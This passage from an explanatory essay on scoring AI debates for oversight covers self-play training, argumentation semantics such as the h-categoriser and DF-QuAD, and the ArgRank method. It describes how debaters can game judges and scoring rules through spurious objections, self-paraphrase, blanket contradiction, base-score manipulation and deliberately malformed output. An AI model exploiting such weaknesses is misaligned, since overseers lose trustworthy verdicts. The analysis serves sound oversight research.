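| Single speech: persuasiveness (1–5) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| Single speech: persuasiveness (1–5) | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.01 | 3.47 |
| Single speech: preferred (rest are ties) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 28% |
| Single speech: preferred (rest are ties) | DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 20% |
| Whole debate: opinion moved towards it | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 13% |
| Whole debate: opinion moved towards it | DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 30% |

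TreeDebater is ahead on every line, but the samples are small. The single-speech preferences come from 60 comparisons for Gemini and 66 for DeepSeek, and the whole debates covered only four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued it. In the whole debates with DeepSeek, listeners also found Agent4Debate's rebuttals and closing speeches slightly more persuasive than TreeDebater's.

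It is also unclear how much of TreeDebater's advantage comes from looking ahead. Agent4Debate regularly ran over time, and the researchers cut its speeches off at the limit, so it may have lost some debates because its endings were missing. More than half of the actions available to TreeDebater in the debates had a match in its rehearsal trees, which suggests that the preparation was relevant. But when Wang and colleagues tested the system without the trees, they measured how varied its actions were, not how often it won. Their results support the system as a whole more than they support the strength formula.

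### Estimating the worth of a speech from samples

The remaining approach is to let the debaters continue from a given speech several times and see how the judge decides. This needs no separate scorer for arguments, and it can supply a training signal for the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used it to train Llama 3 8B, which debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. For the judge, the researchers trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts so that its stated confidence would match its accuracy.

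Each debate has two turns, and in each turn both sides speak at the same time. The researchers pick one debater as the target. In the first turn, the target produces two alternative speeches and the opponent produces one, which gives two versions of the debate. In the second turn, the target produces two speeches in each version. The judge gives a confidence for each of the four complete transcripts. A second-turn speech appears in one transcript and gets that transcript's confidence as its score. A first-turn speech appears in two and gets their average. For example, if one opening leads to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 and the alternative leads to 0.6 and 0.5, their scores are 0.70 and 0.55.

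Each such tree gives three pairs of speeches, one pair from the first turn and two pairs from the second. The speeches in a pair respond to the same situation. The model learns to prefer the higher-scoring speech in each pair, and to prefer it more strongly when the gap in scores is larger. The target probability of preferring speech y₀ to speech y₁ is σ(7 × (r₀ − r₁)), where r₀ and r₁ are their scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0.15 gives a target of about 74%. In tests after one round of training, models that learned from the size of the gap beat a model that learned only which speech was better.

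These scores are averages, whereas backward induction uses the best reply. In the example at the start of this section, an average over B's replies would rate A's two openings as equal. The sampling here is even sparser, because the opponent gives only one second-turn speech in each version of the debate. If a devastating reply exists but the opponent rarely produces it, the opening's score will hardly reflect it. Self-play should reduce this problem, because the opponent improves along with the model and produces good replies more often. In the earlier formula, q rises towards 1 and the average approaches the worst case, but it can't reach the worst case if the model never produces the reply.

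The trained model became a much better debater. It won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from different points in training, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained an adviser to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy did not improve. The debaters had learned to quote the story about twice as much, while the adviser quoted it less and repeated itself more.

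But the debaters seem to have won mainly through their evidence and hardly at all by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two opposed advisers who never saw each other's. Debates with only one turn, which leave no room for refutation, produced the same accuracy as debates with two. In that setting, the value of a speech depended very little on the replies to it, so looking further ahead would not have taught the debaters much. The models were small by present standards and the task was reading comprehension, so the result may not carry over to other debates. But in 2026, Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, with stronger models and problems in code and logic.

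Replies may matter more in training than in a single debate. Kenton and colleagues also sample continuations, but they branch at one randomly chosen turn. They keep everything before that turn fixed while the model produces several alternatives, so differences in reward reflect that turn and whatever follows it. Debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, and adding a rebuttal compensated for this. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Sampling more continuations would not have corrected this, because the judge that accepted those objections also decided the outcome of every sample.

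## Strength from attacks and supports

We can also compute strengths from the argument tree alone, without asking for a verdict or imagining how the debate might have continued. Someone lists which utterances attack or support which others, and a fixed rule turns the list into scores. The scores measure structural robustness, though some rules also factor in how good each utterance seemed before anyone replied to it.

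### Accepted and rejected arguments

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) laid the foundation for most of these rules. Dung represents a debate as a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them, and ignores what the arguments contain. (Later frameworks such as ASPIC+ also represent the premises and rules inside each argument.) A set of arguments S defends an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. To find what a cautious person should accept, we apply F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes. Unattacked arguments enter first, followed by the arguments they defend. Dung calls the final set the grounded extension. In the grounded labelling, its members are labelled in, the arguments they attack are labelled out, and all others are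 labelled undecided.

In the bridge debate, the process stops almost at once:

```
F(empty set)  = {a2, b2}    nothing attacks a2 or b2
F({a2, b2})   = {a2, b2}    a2 attacks b1, but nothing attacks b2
```

The rule Prakken describes gives the same labels. Without b2, the second step would have added a1, an outcome argumentation theorists call reinstatement.

Dung illustrates the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" with a quarrel between representatives of two countries at war. The first says that negotiations are impossible because the other's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so if the quarrel ended there, both would be undecided. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. Nobody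 answers this argument, so it is accepted and reinstates his opening argument, even though nobody has checked whether the charge of terrorism is true.

If b1 and a2 attack each other, Prakken's rule allows three labellings. The most cautious is the grounded labelling, which leaves both arguments undecided, and a1 is still out because of b2.

Two or three labels may be enough for four utterances, but they are too coarse for a long debate. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, give online debating platforms as an example. Utterance a1 would be labelled out whether B had one unanswered objection or twenty. The labels would also be a poor training signal, because A's rebuttal of b1 doesn't change a1's label as long as b2 stands.

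### The h-categoriser

Besnard and Hunter proposed one of the simplest graded rules, the h-categoriser, in 2001. The strength of an utterance x is

```
Cat(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of Cat(y) over every y that directly attacks x)
```

An utterance that nobody attacks has a sum of 0 and therefore a strength of 1. Attacks lower the strength towards 0 but never reach it, and a strong attacker does more damage than a weak one. We score the bridge debate from the bottom of the tree upwards:

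```
Cat(a2) = 1
Cat(b2) = 1
Cat(b1) = 1 / (1 + 1)        = 0.5
Cat(a1) = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1)  = 0.4
```

A now gets some credit for the rebuttal. Without a2, b1 would have kept its full strength and a1 would have scored 1/3 instead of 0.4. But B also gets some credit for the refuted objection, since a1 would have scored 0.5 if B had made only the point about the flood. Answering b2 would help A more than answering b1 did, because it would raise a1 from 0.4 to 0.5.

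The rule was originally for trees and other graphs without loops. Later researchers extended it to all graphs, and *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) cites a proof that every graph has exactly one set of values that fits the formula. For example, if b1 and a2 attack each other, both have strength x = 1/(1 + x), or about 0.62, and utterance a1 scores 0.38 instead of 0.4. The choice of arrows decides who wins the exchange about the load under the labelling rule, but it hardly affects a1's score here.

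### DF-QuAD

The h-categoriser has no place for support, and it treats a careful objection and a silly one alike until somebody replies to them. DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, developed for design decisions, addresses both problems. Each utterance x starts with a base score τ(x) between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone responds. The rule then combines the strengths of all its attackers into one attacking force v⁻, and those of all its supporters into one supporting force v⁺. For strengths s₁ to sₙ, the combined force is

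```
v = 1 − (1 − s1) × (1 − s2) × ... × (1 − sn)
```

or 0 if there are none. The final strength σ(x) depends on which force is greater:

```
σ(x) = τ(x) × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺))              if v⁻ is at least v⁺
σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × (v⁺ − v⁻)       if v⁺ is greater
```

Attacks move an utterance from its base score towards 0, and supports move it towards 1. If the attacks and supports are equally strong, the utterance keeps its base score.

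Suppose all four utterances in the bridge debate have a base score of 0.5. There are no supporters, so v⁺ is always 0:

```
σ(a2) = 0.5
σ(b2) = 0.5
σ(b1) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)    = 0.25
v⁻ for a1 = 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.625
σ(a1) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.625)  = 0.1875
```

The arguments rank in the same order as with the h-categoriser, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. a2 keeps its base score of 0.5 because nobody attacked it. The 0.1875 for a1 is not the probability that the bridge passed its test or is safe.

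How we draw the links matters even more when arguments can support each other as well as attack. Suppose A adds that inspectors found no damage in July, again with a base score of 0.5. If we draw this as an attack on b2, then b2 falls to 0.25 and a1 rises to 0.28. If we draw it as support for a1, then a1 rises to 0.44. Both drawings are reasonable, since the inspection answers the worry about the flood and is also evidence that the bridge is safe.

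The "DF" in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free". In the older QuAD rule, an utterance with both attackers and supporters gets the average of two scores, one that counts only the attacks and one that counts only the supports, so a weak objection can lower its score a lot. In an example from Rago and colleagues, engineers are deciding how to control the ventilation of a dining room. One supporting argument, about user satisfaction, raises the strength of the option of letting users control it to 0.950. Someone then objects that careless users could cause losses. The option's strength falls to 0.675 under QuAD, but only to 0.850 under DF-QuAD.

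These results are for an option with a base score of 0.5, a support of strength 0.9 and an objection of strength 0.2. Even if the objection's strength were almost zero, QuAD would average 0.95 with 0.5 and give 0.725. Rago and colleagues think such a jump may be acceptable in some settings, such as public consultations. It would be bad in AI debate, because a debater could earn a large reward for any objection, however weak. The rules give the same result on the bridge debate, which has no supporting arguments.

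### Where base scores come from

The links and base scores fully determine DF-QuAD's result, so the base scores are one of the main places where a judge's opinion enters. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) lists several sources for base scores. For engineering decisions, experts have set them directly or derived them from fixed criteria. A version called QuAD-V computes them from users' votes for and against each argument, and other methods use one person's preferences. In AI debate, a judge could rate each utterance on its own before looking at the replies.

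A base score of 0.5 for everything may look neutral, but it is a substantive choice. With base scores of 1, DF-QuAD gives back the grounded labelling, and a2 and b2 score 1 while b1 and a1 score 0. With separate scores for each utterance, the strength of a1 in the bridge debate is

```
σ(a1) = τ(a1) × [1 − τ(b1) × (1 − τ(a2))] × [1 − τ(b2)]
```

Three judges who agree about all the links can therefore reach very different results:

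| Base scores | a1 | b1 | a2 | b2 | Final strength of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Trusts the test, doubts the flood | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Trusts the test and the flood | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The last two judges disagree only about b2, but a1 is almost nine times as strong for one as for the other. The tree contributes very little to this difference.

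We can at least predict which way a base score pushes the result. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), which applies such rules to fact-checking, proves that DF-QuAD has a property called base score contestability. Raising the base score of an argument on the main claim's side never weakens the claim, and raising the base score of an opposing argument never strengthens it. This helps an auditor ask how far b2's base score would have to fall before the result changed. In the ventilation example, the two options tie if the objection about careless users has a base score of 0.05. But Rago and colleagues warn that this kind of calculation is undesirable where people might manipulate the result. A debater who could influence the base scores would know which ones to change.

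### One good objection or several refuted ones

The ranking also depends on the choice of rule. Bonzon and colleagues applied five rules to the same graph of five arguments and got four different orders, which agreed only on the best and the worst argument. They therefore also compared the rules by their general properties, and recommend six of these properties as basic requirements. The ranking should depend only on the attacks, and unconnected arguments should not affect each other. An unattacked argument should rank above every attacked one, and all unattacked arguments should rank equally. Any two arguments should be comparable. Finally, adding a line of attack that ends in an unanswered objection should weaken an argument.

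The h-categoriser has all six properties. The properties are meant for rules without base scores, though, and DF-QuAD ranks unattacked arguments differently if their base scores differ. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD also lacks strict monotonicity, which an alternative called the quadratic energy model has. Roughly, strict monotonicity requires every improvement in an argument's attackers or supporters to change its strength. In DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 maximises the combined attacking force, so further attacks make no difference. If b2 had a strength of 1, a1 would score 0 and A would gain nothing by rebutting b1.

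Some attractive properties are incompatible, such as cardinality precedence and quality precedence. Given two arguments, cardinality precedence requires the one with fewer direct attackers to rank higher, while quality precedence requires the one with the strongest attacker to rank lower. Suppose one claim faces a single unanswered objection and another faces two objections that the speaker has refuted. Cardinality precedence favours the first claim, but quality precedence favours the second because an unanswered objection is stronger than a refuted one.

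The h-categoriser and DF-QuAD satisfy neither, so their answer depends on the number of refuted objections. In the table, each refuted objection has one unanswered reply, and all base scores in DF-QuAD are 0.5:

| Objections to the claim | Grounded labelling | h-categoriser | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, unanswered | out | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One, refuted | in | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Two, refuted | in | 0.50 | 0.28 |
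| Three, refuted | in | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Four, refuted | in | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Under both graded rules, a claim with four objections, all successfully answered, scores lower than a claim whose only objection is unanswered. Bonzon and colleagues use nearly the same case to divide rules into two classes, according to whether successfully defending an argument against every attack protects it completely.

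The lower score is partly justified. If each rebuttal independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four objections still stands. Rahwan and colleagues' participants also had less confidence in an argument after someone had attacked and defended it. But in AI debate, a penalty for refuted objections gives debaters a reason to produce as many as they can, and some critics in training have learned to win with spurious ones. DF-QuAD avoids the penalty only if the judge gives the rebuttals a base score of 1, which reduces the objections to 0. A designer who expects debaters to exploit the scores should probably prefer a rule closer to quality precedence, even though it will sometimes overrate a rebuttal.

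### Whether language models rank arguments in the same way

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can reproduce these rankings from a transcript, which would remove the need to draw the tree. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The debates came from two collections in which people had already marked the attacks and supports. One has the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The other has short debates from DebatePedia, a site that collected arguments for and against various proposals. The study used 19 of these for testing, with about 13 arguments each, and three as examples in the prompts.

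The models saw the arguments as a numbered list in their original order, without the links, and had to rank them from strong to weak. The reference ranking came from the older QuAD rule with a base score of 0.5 for every argument. The plain prompt asked for a ranking by logical strength and by the connections of attack and support. Other prompts added one or three solved examples, asked the model to work out the links first, or did both. Each model ranked each debate three times. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with QuAD's ranking, which is 1 if the orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated:

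| Prompt | DebatePedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Links first, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Links first, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Links first, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

With the plain prompt, the models' rankings barely correlated with QuAD's. The best prompt produced moderate agreement, and GPT-4o did best on DebatePedia, with a correlation of 0.54. Even with this prompt, the models did worse on longer debates, and the correlation fell from 0.43 on the play's 11-argument act to 0.33 and 0.28 on the longer acts.

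The order of the arguments also mattered, although it does not affect QuAD's scores. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the lists for Llama 3 70B without changing the links. With the best prompt, the model's correlation with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Under the plain prompt, the models also agreed with QuAD more on short arguments than on most longer ones, and hardly at all on arguments in the third quarter of a debate. Prompting the models to work through the links, with examples, removed most of the effect of length and some of the effect of position. But a quarter of a DebatePedia debate contains only about three arguments, so these comparisons are rough.

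Larger models did better. On DebatePedia with the best prompt, the correlation was 0.38 for Llama 3 8B, 0.45 for the 70B model and 0.56 for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, reached only 0.28, partly because its answers often didn't follow the required format. All these models are old now, and newer ones may well do better. The tested models may have seen the debates in training, since both collections date from 2014 or earlier, and the researchers suspect that some of the better results came from memorization.

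A model can judge arguments well and still have a low correlation with the QuAD ranking, because QuAD ignores the content of the arguments. In a debate on random breath tests for drivers, one argument cites a report that crashes involving alcohol were 20% lower in American states with sobriety checkpoints. QuAD puts this argument joint last of eight, with a score of 0.25, because one other argument attacks it. An argument that the police catch most drunk drivers in other ways scores 0.5, because nobody replied to it. A model that ranks the argument with the crash figures higher will agree less with QuAD, but many people would rank it higher too. Four of the eight arguments also have the same QuAD score, so a model that must put all eight in order can miss perfect agreement without misjudging any of them. The plain prompt also doesn't mention that all arguments start equal, so some of the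 benefit of the examples may come from showing the models what kind of ranking the researchers wanted.

The study is more informative about finding the links, a task with clearer answers. Sanayei and colleagues counted a link as correct only if the model identified both arguments and the type of link correctly. They measured success by F1, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when links are missing or invented. With three examples, the models averaged 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play. An overseer could therefore ask a model for the links, have a person check them, and use a formula for the ranking.

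The check would be important because one wrong link can change a score more than the choice of formula does. In the bridge debate, with base scores of 0.5, a1 has a DF-QuAD strength of 0.19. If the model misses the link from b2, the strength doubles to 0.38. If it mistakes a2, A's own rebuttal, for an attack on a1, the strength falls to 0.06.

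## ArgRank: PageRank applied to a debate

The methods in the previous section need someone to decide which utterances attack or support which others. In ArgRank, which Bricman and colleagues designed, a language model instead rates how far each utterance supports or attacks every other one. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then turns the ratings into a strength for each utterance. Nobody has to draw a tree, set base scores or choose a winner. An utterance is strong if other strong utterances support it, which is a kind of structural robustness.

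### The problem of the contrarian

Debaters who argue in ordinary language have no agreed axioms, so a critic doesn't have to find a faulty step, as they would in a mathematical proof. If contradicting a claim were enough to undermine it, B could win the bridge debate by answering "no, it isn't" to everything A said. A sensible judge would reject this tactic, but Bricman and colleagues wanted a method that needs no judge, so they needed another way to stop a debater from winning by denying everything.

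They turned to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, without any belief having to be a foundation for the rest. On this view, an opponent must contradict A with statements that cohere with each other and withstand A's counterattacks. Statements cohere if they support each other, and perhaps also if they attack a common target. A contrarian who says first that there was no load test and then that the test used half the design load has contradicted A twice, but has also contradicted himself.

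Dung's framework already describes sets of arguments that defend each other, but its attacks and labels are all-or-nothing. Bricman and colleagues found this too coarse for training, so they used numbers for both attacks and labels.

### From pairs of sentences to a score

The numbers for the links come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. People have labelled hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs in this way, and developers train models to reproduce the labels. Before such a model picks a label, it computes a number called a logit for each of the three options, with a higher logit for a more likely option. ArgRank ignores the logit for "neither" and puts the other two through a softmax function, which turns them into a weight between 0 and 1:

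```
w(y→x) = e^E / (e^E + e^C)

E = the logit for "y entails x"
C = the logit for "y contradicts x"
```

A weight near 1 means that y strongly supports x, a weight near 0 means that y attacks x, and a weight around 0.5 is supposed to mean that y does neither. The model scores every pair in both directions, because y may entail x even when x doesn't entail y. Four utterances make 12 ordered pairs, and a hundred make 9,900.

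ArgRank then runs PageRank on the resulting graph. We can picture a reader who keeps jumping from one utterance to another. Most of the time the reader follows a link from the current utterance, choosing links in proportion to their weights, and occasionally the reader picks any utterance at random. The rank of an utterance is the share of time that the reader spends on it in the long run:

```
r(x) = (1 − d)/n + d × the sum over y of [ r(y) × w(y→x) / W(y) ]
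```

Here n is the number of utterances, W(y) is the total weight of the links leaving y, and d, the damping factor, is the probability of following a link, usually 0.85. The computer starts with equal ranks and applies the formula repeatedly until the ranks stop changing. The ranks always add up to 1, so one utterance's rank can rise only if another's falls.

Finally, ArgRank averages the ranks of each debater's utterances and rescales the averages so that they also add up to 1. In a long debate, it can ignore all but each debater's most recent utterances. The method works for any number of debaters, whereas it is unclear how a human judge should choose one winner among many.

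### An earlier PageRank for arguments

Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour (2017), in *"PageRank" for Argument Relevance*, had already applied PageRank to arguments, to help search engines find the most relevant ones on a question such as capital punishment. In their graph, an argument gains rank when other arguments use its conclusion as a premise, and gains more if those arguments rank highly themselves. Seven experts ranked 110 arguments for 32 conclusions, and the PageRank scores correlated with their average judgments, even though the method doesn't use the arguments' content. The resulting dataset, *Webis-ArgRank-17* (2017), is unrelated to Bricman's algorithm despite its name. A later analysis, *Structure or Content?* (2020), found that the links between arguments contribute little to recognising relevance, and that methods which use content and common knowledge do better.

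Wachsmuth and colleagues count only support, and they don't claim that a relevant argument is acceptable. Their case for PageRank also assumes that the writer of an argument can't control who else reuses its conclusion, so each reuse is independent evidence that the conclusion matters. They suggest ignoring links between arguments on the same web page to make manipulation harder. The assumption fails in a debate between two parties, because each debater writes about half of the utterances and ArgRank counts the support that a debater's utterances give each other.

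### The bridge debate

Suppose the model gives a weight of 0 to each of the three attacks in the bridge debate and 0.5 to every other link. The table shows the weight of the link from each row's utterance to each column's utterance. No utterance links to itself.

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| b1 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
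| b2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Utterance a1 divides the rank it passes on equally among the other three. Each of the others attacks one utterance and divides its rank equally between the remaining two. With d = 0.85, the formula becomes:

```
r(a1) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × [ r(a2)/2 ]                       = 0.168
r(a2) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × [ r(a1)/3 + r(b1)/2 + r(b2)/2 ]   = 0.308
r(b1) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × [ r(a1)/3 + r(b2)/2 ]             = 0.216
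r(b2) = 0.0375 + 0.85 × [ r(a1)/3 + r(a2)/2 + r(b1)/2 ]   = 0.308
```

The average is 0.238 for A and 0.262 for B. After rescaling, A has 0.476 and B has 0.524, so B is slightly ahead. The utterances rank in the same order as under the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD, with a2 and b2 at the top, then b1, then a1.

### What happens to the rank that an attack withholds

Under the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD, an attack lowers the strength of its target directly. PageRank has no negative links, so the most an attacker can do is give its target nothing. But the attacker still passes on the same total amount of rank, and whatever it withholds from the target goes to other utterances. Who benefits depends on the other links, as small changes to the bridge debate show:

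| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| a2 does not attack b1 (weight 0.5) | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| a2 also supports a1 (weight 1) | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| b1 also attacks a2 (weight 0) | 0.379 | 0.621 |

The second row shows that A's rebuttal is worth making, since a1 would have a rank of only 0.126 without it. This fits Bricman and colleagues' claim that attacks do little harm if other utterances attack the attackers. But b1 passes no rank to a1 whether or not A has refuted it. The benefit to a1 comes from a2, which now divides its rank between a1 and b2 instead of among three utterances. Refuting b1 therefore also raises the rank of b2, the objection A never answered, from 0.281 to 0.308.

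In the third row, A takes the lead because one of A's utterances supports the other, even though A still hasn't answered B's point about the flood. Giving A some credit is reasonable, since the full design load makes the test more convincing. However, a debater could get the same credit by repeating a claim in different words, because a paraphrase and the original entail each other.

The last row matters most in practice. If a2 contradicts b1, then b1 also contradicts a2, and an inference model will probably give both links a low weight. Utterance b1 then attacks everything A has said, so b2 receives all the rank that b1 passes on and rises to 0.382. This gives B a clear win, although nobody has offered any evidence about the flood. Under the h-categoriser, making the same contradiction mutual lowered a1 only from 0.40 to 0.38.

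This weakens ArgRank's answer to the contrarian. Suppose A makes two claims that fully support each other, and B denies each with a separate remark. If each remark contradicts only the claim it denies and all other links are neutral, A wins by 0.58 to 0.42, as a coherentist would expect. If instead each remark contradicts both claims and each claim contradicts both remarks, rank moves between the two sides only through the reader's random jumps, and they tie. They tie even if B's remarks barely support each other, because PageRank divides each link's weight by the total weight leaving the utterance. If one of B's remarks has only one link with any weight, that link carries all the rank the remark passes on through its links, whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1.

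For the same reason, an utterance that attacks all the others equally has the same effect as one that supports them all equally. If each side has made just one utterance, the result is always a tie, because each utterance can pass its rank only to the other one and a softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0.

The weights can also mislead because ArgRank computes them without the logit for "neither". Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that a2 neither entails nor contradicts a1, 4% that it entails a1, and 1% that it contradicts a1. The softmax uses only the last two, so the weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which looks like strong support. In the bridge debate, any weight above about 0.77 on this link would put A ahead, so A could win because of an entailment to which the model gives only a 4% probability.

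### Tests against logic and human verdicts

ArgRank depends heavily on the inference model, so Bricman and colleagues first tested whether such models can tell a valid inference from a fallacy. They wrote a hundred examples of modus tollens, which is valid, and a hundred of denying the antecedent, which is a fallacy. In one matching pair, a dog barks whenever it notices an intruder. The valid example says that the dog isn't barking and concludes that it hasn't noticed an intruder. The fallacious one says that the dog hasn't noticed an intruder and concludes that it isn't barking, which doesn't follow because it may be barking at a cat. Each model read the premises and the conclusion and produced a weight, as in ArgRank.

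The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid example gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen fallacy. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. They had expected larger models to do better, but scores fell steadily with size, from about 0.7 for the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, to about 0.48 for the largest, with 304 million.

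Even the smallest model's success seems to have had little to do with logic. When Bricman and colleagues added and removed negations to make new examples of the same two patterns, all the models scored close to chance. One new example begins, "If the dog detects an intruder, the dog does not bark." The inference is still valid, but it contradicts common knowledge about guard dogs. The researchers conclude that the models were rating how much sense the sentences made. They also cite Wei and colleagues, who found that some abilities get worse as models grow and then recover in still larger ones.

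Few debaters argue in strict modus tollens, so a model could fail this test and still recognise that two ordinary claims conflict. The result is worrying mainly because debate is most useful when the truth is surprising. If the weights depend on what seems plausible, a sound argument for an unexpected conclusion may receive little support. Current language models are far larger and would probably do better on the test, but better weights would not change how PageRank treats an attack.

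For the second test, Bricman and colleagues compared ArgRank's winners with human verdicts. They couldn't find a suitable collection of written debates with official results, so they had ChatGPT write 35 debates of about five rounds each. Three members of the team who hadn't helped to produce the debates judged each one without instructions, and the majority decided the winner. ArgRank chose the same winner in 19 of the 35 debates (54%). With so few debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 70%, so the result is compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to pick the winner.

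The researchers also scored the debates with ASPIC+, the extension of Dung's approach that represents the internal structure of each argument. A side won if the grounded labelling accepted an argument for its position. This method agreed with the human verdicts in 28 of 35 debates (80%, with an interval of about 64% to 90%).

One of the two methods compared wasn't automatic, because someone had to read each debate, rewrite it as formal arguments and decide which premises and rules to prefer. The preferences are needed because many arguments attack each other equally. In the researchers' example, the BBC forecasts a dry day in London and CNN forecasts rain. Neither argument defeats the other until someone adds that the BBC is more trustworthy. Such a preference usually comes from outside the debate and reflects the views of the person encoding it. Part of the 80% may therefore show only that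 one member of a small team tended to agree with the others about who had argued better. Bricman and colleagues don't say whether the encoder had also judged the debates.

The debates may also have been a poor test of ArgRank. The researchers asked ChatGPT for debates in which one side openly contradicts itself, because these should be easy to judge by coherence, but ChatGPT almost never complied. Both sides were usually consistent, and in such debates coherence is little help in deciding which side is right.

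### A reward for DebateGPT

Bricman and colleagues wanted an automatic score mainly to train a model. A pretrained language model, named DebateGPT, wrote both sides of many debates, ArgRank scored them, and an optimizer updated the model to make high-scoring utterances more likely. They then discarded those debates, had the updated model write new ones and repeated the process. Because the model debated itself, its opponent improved as it did. They expected DebateGPT to become skilled at motivated reasoning, like a lawyer who can argue for any client, and hoped that comparing its best cases for opposing positions would show which position was easier to defend.

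Unlike the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, these have no human judge, and a position counts as reasonable if ArgRank scores it highly. This invites an old objection to coherentism, that a well-constructed fairy tale is coherent too. In the earlier example, A's two claims supported each other and B denied each one separately. If B's denials supported each other just as strongly, A and B would tie, even if B had invented both denials.

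Party-neutral facts are meant to help with this. Before a training debate begins, the model generates statements that belong to neither side, which are ranked along with the utterances. Suppose one fact fully supports one of A's claims, contradicts B's denial of it and has neutral links with everything else. A then leads by 0.57 to 0.43, excluding the fact's own rank. A debater therefore has a reason to agree with the facts. But in these experiments a language model wrote the facts, so they could be false, and a debater would have the same reason to agree with a false one.

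Each training debate also has an objective matrix, which sets how much each debater cares about the scores of the others. If r₀ and r₁ are the scores from ArgRank, the first debater's reward is

```
r0' = w00 × r0 + w10 × r1
```

The computer draws the weights at random. The weight on a debater's own score averages 1 and the weight on another debater's score averages 0, so most debaters are rewarded mainly for doing well themselves, but some are also rewarded for helping or harming someone else. In the researchers' example, a debater scores 0.8 and its opponent scores 0.2, with weights of 1.1 and −0.3, so the debater's reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. The objectives appear at the top of the transcript, so the model can learn to adapt to them. Alliances are possible only with three or more debaters. With two, the weights make little difference because the scores add up to 1. The reward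 in this example simplifies to 1.4 × r₀ − 0.3, where r₀ is the debater's own score, so the debater should still try to get the highest score it can.

The last step before each update is sanitization, which sets the reward to 0 if an utterance fails simple checks of form, such as punctuation. This keeps the model from drifting into text that scores well but isn't proper English. But the objective matrix allows negative rewards, so failing a check can also raise a debater's reward. In the example above, a debater with an ArgRank score of 0.1 would have a reward of −0.16, and could raise it to 0 by writing a badly formed sentence.

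To test whether training had worked, the researchers ran 64 six-round debates between the final version of DebateGPT and the original model. The trained model won 38 of them (59%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%). If the two models were equally good, the trained model would win at least this many about one time in twelve, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, since ArgRank appears to have decided these debates as well. A model that had learned to paraphrase itself, for example, might win more often without arguing any better. (Larger versions of GPT-2 also tended to beat smaller ones in similar debates.) Bricman and colleagues did not test whether DebateGPT's debates helped anyone reach a correct answer, but Arnesen and colleagues ran such a test on their own debaters a year later.

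### Bricman's later view

Bricman and colleagues announced the work in July 2023. In the online discussion, one reader called the method for choosing a winner clever but computationally demanding, and saw no evidence that it had made language models better at arguing. The reader also doubted that winning an argument is a reliable sign of truth, for people or for AI systems. When Bricman asked whether the worry was about deception, the reader replied that even an honest search for winning arguments will favour whatever the scoring method rewards. ArgRank's treatment of paraphrases and blanket contradiction is a good example of this problem.

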